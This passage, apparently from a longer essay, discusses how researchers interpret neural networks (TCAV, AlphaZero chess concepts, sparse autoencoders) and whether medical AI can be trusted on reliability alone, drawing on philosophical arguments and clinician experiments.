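2. Run them all through the network and record one layer's activity for each as a list of numbers.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. Its weights form the concept vector, the direction in which the layer's activity tends to move when a drain is present.
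4. Take the training images of one class, such as collapsed lungs, and calculate for each whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class.

The result is a score known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors):

TCAV = images whose class score would rise / all images in the class.

If the class score would rise for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. Researchers repeat the procedure with vectors made from random sets of images, and count the concept as relevant only if its TCAV score differs significantly from those of the random vectors.

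Step 4 is a small intervention, which makes TCAV better evidence than a probe that only reads information out of the network. But TCAV counts the images whose scores rise and ignores the size of the increase, so a concept that raises every score by a negligible amount gets the maximum of 1. The result also depends heavily on the example images. If most of the X-rays with drains came from one hospital, the vector would partly represent the hospital.

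A high score does not mean that the concept explains most of what the network does. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score. It compares the model's accuracy with that of the best classifier that sees only how strongly each listed concept is present:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of model − accuracy of guessing).

If a model is right 90% of the time on a task where guessing is right 50% of the time, a set of concepts that allows 70% accuracy has a completeness of 0.5. The other half of the model's gain over guessing comes from something other than those concepts.

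Even a nearly full list of a model's features can have a completeness of zero. Suppose a model takes ten fair coin tosses as input and outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing any nine of the tosses doesn't help predict the output, because the tenth always decides it. Few real networks are this extreme, but finding most of a model's features may still not be enough to predict its answers.

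The method's main limitation is that somebody has to supply the examples. It can test for chest drains because people already know what they look like, but it cannot find a feature nobody has thought of.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters did not know

AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts inside it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could detect such concepts in another strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that players have no words for, or familiar ideas in a form that the researchers'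 method could not detect.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas of this kind and teach them to grandmasters. They had no examples to start from, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction v in a layer's activity along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the rejected ones:

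v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line.

Here z⁺ is the layer's activity at one step of the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. In practice the two sides must differ by some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy the inequality.

Many directions satisfy these conditions. The researchers chose the one for which

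|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

was smallest. Minimising this sum pushes most of the entries to zero, so the resulting vector depends on only a few of the layer's neurons. One of the two layers they searched has 16,384.

Most of the directions found in this way were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that matched the finished version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. After training on some of those positions, it had to find the right moves in others. Students trained this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's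 games. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of activity that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, and then from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if the second reconstruction was always closer to the original, which removed another 27.1%. Out of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 18 would survive both filters. "Novel" here means uncommon in the sample of human games, so a grandmaster might already know some of the concepts that passed.

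Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but received no names or explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
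|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper reports a 6-point gain for the fourth player, which is correct if the missing puzzle counts as a failure. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

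The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster may have just learned to look for strange, quiet moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They had compared the student networks with others that learned from random positions. It would have helped to do something similar with the grandmasters, by having some of them study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles unrelated to the concepts in the final test. With only four players, the comparison would have been very imprecise, and Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

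*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, reports an intervention test in which strengthening a concept vector inside the network changed the moves the network chose.

The concepts the grandmasters learned still have no proper names. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king's position, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers suggest that the common idea is to exploit weaknesses for long-term advantage while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description fits much good chess, and they admit that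 it may not capture the concept fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

The grandmasters learned from examples and answers, as apprentice chick sexers do, but nobody has yet described AlphaZero's concepts as clearly as Biederman and Shiffrar described the difference between male and female chicks. A good test would be to write such a description and give it to strong players who have not seen the examples.

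### Sparse autoencoders

Most networks don't rank alternatives as AlphaZero does, but researchers can still look for their features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that uses only the first network's activity. They developed it to deal with superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

1. Run a large number of inputs through the original network and record one layer's activity x for each.
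2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, h₁, h₂ and so on. A layer with 1,000 neurons might get 16,000 features. Negative values become zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree.
3. Each feature has its own direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, in the space of the layer's activity. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activity by adding them up:

   x̂ = h₁ · d₁ + h₂ · d₂ + … + a constant.

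4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower

   loss = (distance between x and x̂)² + λ · (h₁ + h₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are on at once.
5. For each feature, a person or a language model examines the inputs that turn it on most strongly and writes a label.

A layer with two neurons shows how the penalty works. Suppose the autoencoder has three unit-length directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the layer's activity is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this activity exactly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7, or by using the third alone at strength 5. The penalty favours the third direction because the total is lower. If the data often contain activity along that direction, the autoencoder will probably learn it, even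 though the layer has no neuron for it.

Researchers label the features only after training, and nothing in the training makes them describable. A larger λ turns more features off but makes the reconstruction less accurate, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label. Researchers also choose the number of features, and a longer list may split one feature into several narrower ones.

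Sparse autoencoders do make interventions easy. Researchers can turn a feature up or down, put the altered activity back into the original network and watch the output. They can also train the network to stop using a feature. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, did this with chest X-rays from CheXpert, in a setting where a spurious feature was strongly linked to the diagnosis. A language model scored the features from a sparse autoencoder for how spurious they looked. The researchers then trained the diagnostic network with a penalty on the features that it had picked out:

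loss = usual loss + λ · average of (influence of the spurious feature on the output)².

This raised accuracy on the worst-served group of patients to the ceiling for the task. Unlike rebalancing, the method doesn't require developers to identify the shortcut first or to have many examples in which the shortcut and the diagnosis disagree.

The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that the chosen features mattered, because the labels alone would not have produced it. But the method depends on shortcuts being recognizable. A language model can reasonably mark down a feature that responds to metal tokens. It would have much less evidence for marking down one that responds to the device traces in Bender and colleagues' images, which look like ordinary tissue to everyone.

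### The state of the field

Researchers now disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are needed. Sparse autoencoders became popular because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the mixed responses in InceptionV1, an early image network, came mostly from problems with its design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that with an improved design and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer are easy to interpret.

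Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job, if a neuron that responds in two opposite directions is counted as two. He calls the figures preliminary and the argument a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on how closely related two things must be to count as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether descriptions of single neurons are good enough to use. They chose neurons in language models partly by their automated descriptions, with no extra training. Steering a model's behaviour with those neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

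Two of the largest research groups have scaled back their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific problems and measuring the results, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an update from the same team on "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks" (SAEs are sparse autoencoders).

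Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a network's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. That work requires correct descriptions of only a few features.

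These groups mostly study language models. Their results may carry over only partly to medical images, because people can usually understand a sentence that activates a feature but may be unable to see what activates a feature in a scan.

### Plausible names that are wrong

Methods that produce fluent descriptions make wrong names harder to spot. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn another model's internal activity into text, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from that text. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding but did not explicitly reward true descriptions. If the first copy wrote "the user is a nurse" whenever the user mentioned a hospital, and the second copy learned to read that sentence as a mention of a hospital, the rebuilding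 could be perfect even if the user was not a nurse. In practice, the descriptions grew more informative during training, and the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods.

A wrong name can also come from looking at only half of what a feature does. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of those cases, it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool that described the neuron used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection. Cammarata also says that in 2019 he and a colleague misread a circuit that became standard evidence for superposition. They thought a car feature was hidden among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron does.

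In medical images, a wrong name can fit nearly all the data. Suppose the 20 X-rays that a learned feature responds to most strongly all show fluid around the lungs, and researchers label the feature "fluid". At the hospital where the X-rays were taken, 90% of patients with fluid are X-rayed on a portable scanner, compared with 10% of other patients, so the feature could be responding to the scanner instead. The table gives the feature's average strength in an invented set of images.

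| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner | All patients at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| No fluid | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

"Fluid" is the wrong name for this feature, because changing the scanner changes the feature by 0.7, while fluid changes it by only 0.1. The name still looks excellent in the last column, and it would predict the feature's strength well on any new sample from this hospital. Examining more of the strongest examples would not reveal the mistake, since most of them would show both fluid and the marks of a portable scanner. Researchers would need to compare patients with fluid who were X-rayed on the fixed scanner with patients without fluid who were X-rayed on the portable one.

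They would make that comparison only if they suspected the scanner. A convincing label makes them less likely to suspect it, because a doctor would hope to find a feature called "fluid" in a network that detects fluid. If a hospital with only fixed scanners then adopted the model, the feature would average 0.2 in patients with fluid and 0.1 in everyone else.

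## Whether a reliable model needs reasons to be trusted

A hospital would have learned more about the "fluid" feature by ignoring its name and testing the model on images from fixed scanners. Some philosophers think doctors can rely on any medical model if tests like this show that it works, even if nobody can say how. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the person who holds it cannot give reasons for it.

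### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this position by comparing neural networks with other medical treatments. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) explains the argument roughly as follows.

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, explanations often mislead, so testing is a better guide.
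3. Neural networks learn associations rather than causes, so describing what they respond to would not explain the disease.
4. Doctors should therefore judge a network as they judge other treatments, by testing whether it helps patients, preferably in randomised trials.

The first premise is easy to support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood.

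For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. In later trials, patients lived just as long after less drastic operations. This shows that an explanation cannot replace a test, although ideas about causes still help researchers decide what to test.

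The third premise is true but proves less than it seems to. A hospital that found a network was responding to metal tokens in the corner of an X-ray would learn nothing about pneumonia, but it would have a reason not to buy the network.

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a hard case for the argument that a reliable model can be trusted without reasons. A defender can say the mistake would have been to use the model for sending patients home without testing it for that purpose. A trial would have exposed the problem, but only through the deaths of patients with asthma, whereas the project's researchers found it by reading a rule.

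### Indicators of reliability

Durán and Jongsma defend a version of this position, called computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. They argue that if a second program explains how a black box classifies moles, doctors need a reason to believe that program, which may be just as hard to inspect.

That worry is justified for the attribution maps that barely change when a network's weights are randomized, but not for a model simple enough for people to read directly. By reliabilism's standard, doctors could also trust the second program if tests showed its explanations were usually right.

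Computational reliabilism holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable. The formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, if the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy, if an unreliable system produced the earlier ones by luck).

Grote objects that this sets a very low bar. A model that is right 55% of the time satisfies the inequality if the alternative is a model that guesses, but no hospital would want it. The theory therefore depends on what it counts as evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of robustness, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge.

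Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types.

| Type of indicator | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy on new data, robustness, handling of errors, careful collection of data, a record of which methods have worked or failed before |
| Scientific practice | Experts' choices in building and using the system, and how well it fits accepted theories and concepts |
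| Social assessment | Debate among researchers, attempts to replicate results, agreement on how much evidence is enough |

Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as an indicator. They call it necessary in one place but say in another that algorithms don't always need more of it. Ferrario and Loi (2022) note this inconsistency in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* and think the second claim fits reliabilism better.

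Durán uses an example to show why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces, and it had an AUC of 0.954. (Durán treats this as 95% accuracy, but such an AUC typically corresponds to about 88%.) When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had not simply memorised noise. But this check can't show whether the pattern lay in the faces or in how people took and collected the two sets of photographs.

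Durán objects mainly that the network had no connection with psychology, law or social research on crime. Requiring such a connection of every model would exclude too much. In 2017 eye doctors had no theory of how men's and women's retinas differ, so the networks that predicted sex from retinal photographs had little connection with accepted knowledge either. The labels are a more important difference between the two cases. A criminal conviction depends partly on whom the police arrest and what the law forbids, whereas a patient's recorded sex does not depend on anyone's opinion of the photograph. People can investigate the labels and the sources of the photographs without naming any of the network's features.

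Durán does allow trust in a system with no basis in theory once researchers have tested its results and fitted them into what they already know. He also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

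Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator should have or what to do when they conflict. A hospital could use his list to decide what evidence to collect, but not whether it has collected enough.

### The clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour devised a well-known objection to reliabilism. A man called Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified. BonJour considered it irrational, because as far as Norman can tell, it is only a hunch.

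A doctor who uses a validated model has evidence that it works. Ferrario and Loi distinguish this tested reliability from "mere, untested reliability". Even someone who thinks that a justified belief requires evidence can accept the model's answer, since its test results are evidence.

Norman could get similar evidence by keeping a diary. Suppose he writes down 200 beliefs about where the president is, checks them against the news and finds that 190 were right. He can expect to be right about 95% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, although he still doesn't know how his power works. Hatcheries had this kind of evidence about chick sexers.

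But if all 200 entries in the diary come from days when the president was in the United States, Norman has much less reason to trust his next belief when the president is abroad. Someone who knew how the power worked might be able to say whether it depends on distance, while Norman can only collect more entries. A hospital with a validated black-box model has the same difficulty when it buys a new scanner, because it doesn't know whether the change affects the model's accuracy.

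Some people who use validated models may still be in Norman's original position. Under Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it. The system's makers must have followed suitable indicators of reliability, but the user need not know that they did. A doctor who downloaded an unfamiliar diagnostic app that happened to be reliable would count as justified, which is very close to the conclusion BonJour attacked. It seems better to require that the doctor has seen evidence that the app is reliable, or has good reason to think someone competent has checked that evidence.

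### What a randomised trial adds

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive a treatment. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, so researchers can calculate

average effect = average outcome with the treatment − average outcome without it.

Developers usually test medical networks on old cases. These tests cannot show whether using a network would help anyone, because no patient's care depends on its answers.

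In an invented example, 100 patients have a disease. Doctors working alone would find 80 of them. The network finds 90, including 15 of the 20 the doctors would miss. But when the doctors use the network, they dismiss ten of those 15 warnings as false alarms. The network also misses five patients the doctors would have found, and the doctors change their minds about three of them. The doctors using the network therefore find 82 patients, compared with 90 for the network alone.

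| | Doctors alone | Network alone | Doctors with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the 80 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| Found among the other 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 82 |

A test on old cases compares the first two columns and suggests that the network would find ten more of every 100 patients with the disease. A trial compares the first and last columns, where the gain is two patients. If treatment saves one in ten of the patients whom doctors find, the test suggests one life saved for every 100 patients with the disease, while the trial would show one for every 500.

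Testing a network in actual use also reveals practical problems. Grote cites work by Beede and colleagues on a network that, during development, had detected diabetic eye disease better than eye specialists. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs impossible to grade.

A successful trial may reveal less about a network than about a drug. Grote argues that a drug's effect often carries over to new hospitals if the trial included the relevant kinds of patient, whereas a network may fail at another hospital in the same city. Philosophers of science dispute how well drug results carry over, as he acknowledges, but the difference is plausible because a tablet contains the same ingredients everywhere, while the image a network receives depends on the scanner, its settings and the staff.

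The product can change too, and a trial might not apply to a network that its developer has since retrained. Researchers also understand most drugs better than anyone understands an unnamed feature. Even when they don't know why a drug works, they can usually measure how the body absorbs it and how quickly it leaves. This helps doctors predict, for example, that a patient with failing kidneys will need a smaller dose.

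The analogy therefore supports trusting a fixed version of a network that has helped patients in trials at several hospitals. It offers much less support for trusting a network that has only scored well on old cases. Such a network is more like a drug that has done well only in the laboratory, and about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval.

### Models that people can read

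The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An interpretable model is one whose workings people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few measurements. Her main reasons were that explanations added after training can misrepresent a black box and that interpretable models are often just as accurate.

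The second claim relies partly on the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well. At least one of those models may be simple. That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Developers have sometimes built interpretable models that are as accurate as opaque ones. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) describes a stroke-prediction model by Letham and colleagues that was as accurate as the best machine-learning methods and as easy to interpret as the scoring systems doctors already used. Such models have an advantage when the data consist of items that already have names, such as age and past diagnoses. Images consist of pixels, which have no such names, and Grote notes that the breakthrough studies in which machines matched experts at diagnosing from images all used deep networks.

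Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* is a qualified defence of interpretable models. Grote doubts that a regression or a set of rules could replace the best networks for analysing images, but he is more hopeful about networks with some interpretable parts. His main example is a network by Barnett and colleagues (2021) that estimates whether a lump in a mammogram is cancerous. The network compares the lump's edge with typical examples it has learned, and training penalises it for using irrelevant parts of the image. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of the training images to show it where to look.

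The network's AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote points out that it is unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, so nobody knows how much accuracy was lost by restricting it. The method also requires experts who already know what to look for. Radiologists could mark the edge of a lump, but in 2017 nobody could have marked the features that distinguish a man's retina from a woman's. A network restricted to known features loses any accuracy that the unnamed ones would add.

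BagNets, another of Grote's examples, don't have this limitation. They score small patches of an image separately and add up the scores, so a person can see exactly how much each patch contributed. They came close to the best networks of their time on ImageNet. But a person can't tell from a patch's score what in the patch produced it, so the feature can remain unnamed.

If an interpretable model is less accurate, Grote would still choose it over one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. Some invented figures show what this choice depends on. Suppose a black box is right 95% of the time at most hospitals but 70% at the rest, while an interpretable model is right 90% of the time everywhere. If the black box fails at a share f of hospitals, its average accuracy is

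95 − 25f.

The black box does better on average than the interpretable model as long as f, the share of hospitals where it fails, is below 0.2. If it fails at one hospital in ten, its average is 92.5%. Hospitals that detect the failure can stop using the model, which makes the black box more attractive. But the average doesn't show how badly patients fare at a failing hospital, so a cautious buyer might still choose the interpretable model. The comparison also assumes that the interpretable model is more stable, which developers need to test because a regression can use a shortcut too.

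London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that preferring the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice, because patients benefit only if doctors use a model well, and doctors may use a model better when they understand it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) warns against requiring explanations of black boxes, because at present these would be added after training, and the paper doubts the benefits of such explanations.

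### Experiments with doctors

If explanations help doctors use a model well, they should help doctors notice when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 clinicians from 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

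The clinicians judged two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then judged three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray the model used. The table gives the change from 73.0% in percentage points.

| | No explanations | Explanations |
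|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment rules out neither slight harm nor a useful benefit. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the clinicians had the evidence they needed, but most of it did not change their judgement.

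Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, each of whom read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an attribution map. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), the review that describes the study, rated only eight (15.7%) of the papers it assessed as having a low risk of bias.

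Explanations in words have produced better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

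Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures for wrong advice do not support this.

| Form of advice | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

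The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. These rates are based on four or five wrong answers for each of those two forms of advice, and some radiologists might have made the same mistake without help.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. But it was no longer significant in cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, which were also the cases where the form of advice had the least chance to matter.

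Reviews of other experiments found that explanations had mixed effects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But of the 11 studies it examined on whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's ability, three found that clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

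Explanations may help people without medical training in another way. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people interpreted radiology reports. On tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved their judgement towards the correct answer, perhaps because it prompted them to reconsider their own answer.

A model can also protect doctors by giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians treating simulated cases of acute respiratory failure. The 125 clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions chose the right treatment 55% of the time, compared with 62% for the 134 who did not see them. The difference was not statistically significant. Withholding predictions led to more missed treatments among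 clinicians who had never used AI at work, perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

This method does not require anyone to name a feature, but the model has to assign low confidence to its doubtful answers. A network that relies on a shortcut may assign high confidence to wrong answers.

These experiments test whether a doctor can catch an error in a single case, but a shortcut is hard to detect from one case. If a model tends to predict pneumonia in elderly patients, one such prediction for an 85-year-old looks reasonable. Someone who compares hundreds of predictions, or edits images as DeGrave and colleagues did, is much more likely to notice the pattern. Explanations may therefore be more useful to the people who test a model than to doctors at the bedside, although these experiments do not test that.

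### Reliance, trust and the decision to act

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. He gives the example of a thief who plans to rob a house on Monday because its owner always goes out on Mondays. The thief relies on the owner to leave but does not trust her the way a patient trusts a doctor who has treated him for 15 years.

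Some philosophers say that trust, unlike reliance, requires the other person to have goodwill towards us, or to take our interests into account because they are ours. Others say that trusting people places an obligation on them, so that we can blame them if they let us down. Hatherley argues that an AI system has no goodwill and that it makes no sense to blame it for a wrong diagnosis. He worries that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will lose some of the trust that makes their relationship with a doctor valuable.

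If Hatherley is right that trust requires goodwill, naming a model's features would not give patients grounds to trust it, because a regression on three familiar measurements lacks goodwill just as a deep network does. Patients would need a doctor who takes responsibility for using either model.

Ferrario and Loi use a less demanding notion of trust, in which trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. People can trust a machine in this sense, and the important question is how much checking it needs. A doctor who reviews every output relies on the model without fully trusting it. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations justify less checking by doctors. But they think that if explanations help a doctor use a model well, they could also help the public trust the two working together. Patients may then have more reason to trust the pair because the doctor does not fully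 trust the model. The experiments with clinicians provide only limited support for this view.

A prediction, however reliable, does not settle what a doctor should do. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that the people who deploy a model in high-stakes settings need a moral justification as well as evidence that it works. The paper proposes surrounding the model's outputs with sound human procedures, which it calls a moral "wrapper".

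Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability alone does not justify acting. They describe a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Let p be the predicted chance of infection, B the benefit of early treatment to an infected baby and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Early treatment does more good than harm on average if

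p · B > (1 − p) · H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

If the benefit of treating an infected baby is nine times as large as the harm of treating an uninfected one, doctors should treat any baby whose risk of infection is above 10%. If it is three times as large, the threshold is 25%. A baby with a 15% risk would receive antibiotics under the first judgement but not the second. A well-tested model can estimate the risk, but doctors and parents have to decide how to weigh the benefit against the harm. They would still have to decide this if they knew which features the model used.

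### What reasons are for

Evidence of reliability can serve some of the purposes that people expect reasons to serve. It can help detect errors by showing how often a model is wrong and, if the tests were large enough, for which groups of patients, but it does not show which individual answers are wrong. If a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, its accuracy record cannot be used to tell the 50 errors from the correct answers. Doctors can catch some of those errors with a second test or an independent opinion, without naming the model's features. Reasons are more valuable when errors would otherwise be discovered slowly or only after serious harm, as they would have been for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

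A patient who wants to contest a decision gets little help from a statistic that is the same for everyone. The patient can argue that a named feature was recorded wrongly or should not count, but if the feature has no name, the patient can only challenge the result, perhaps by asking for a biopsy. That may be enough for a diagnosis, which doctors can check in other ways. A forecast that a treatment will not help is harder to challenge, because the patient may never receive the treatment that would prove it wrong.

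Durán and Jongsma reply that patients' freedom to decide depends mainly on having a choice of treatments and information about the risks of each. A black box can provide a ranked list of options for the doctor and patient to discuss. This protects the patient's choice among those options, but not their ability to dispute the ranking.

Someone who wants to learn something new from a model needs reasons, even if the model is reliable. A model with an AUC of 0.97 showed that men's and women's retinas differ, but not how. Reasons can also reveal dangers in advance. In 2020 researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán recounts that another researcher, Favalli, warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, because it blocks signals that help the body fight them. Favalli could raise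 this concern because people knew how the drug acts in the body. If critics had only had a prediction that baricitinib would help, they would have had much less to examine.

Reliability can replace reasons most fully in matters of responsibility. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already answer for decisions based on MRI scans, although few of them could explain how the scanner works. In the same way, a hospital can be responsible for choosing a well-tested model, using it only for the purpose that the tests covered and watching for failures, even if nobody can name the model's features.

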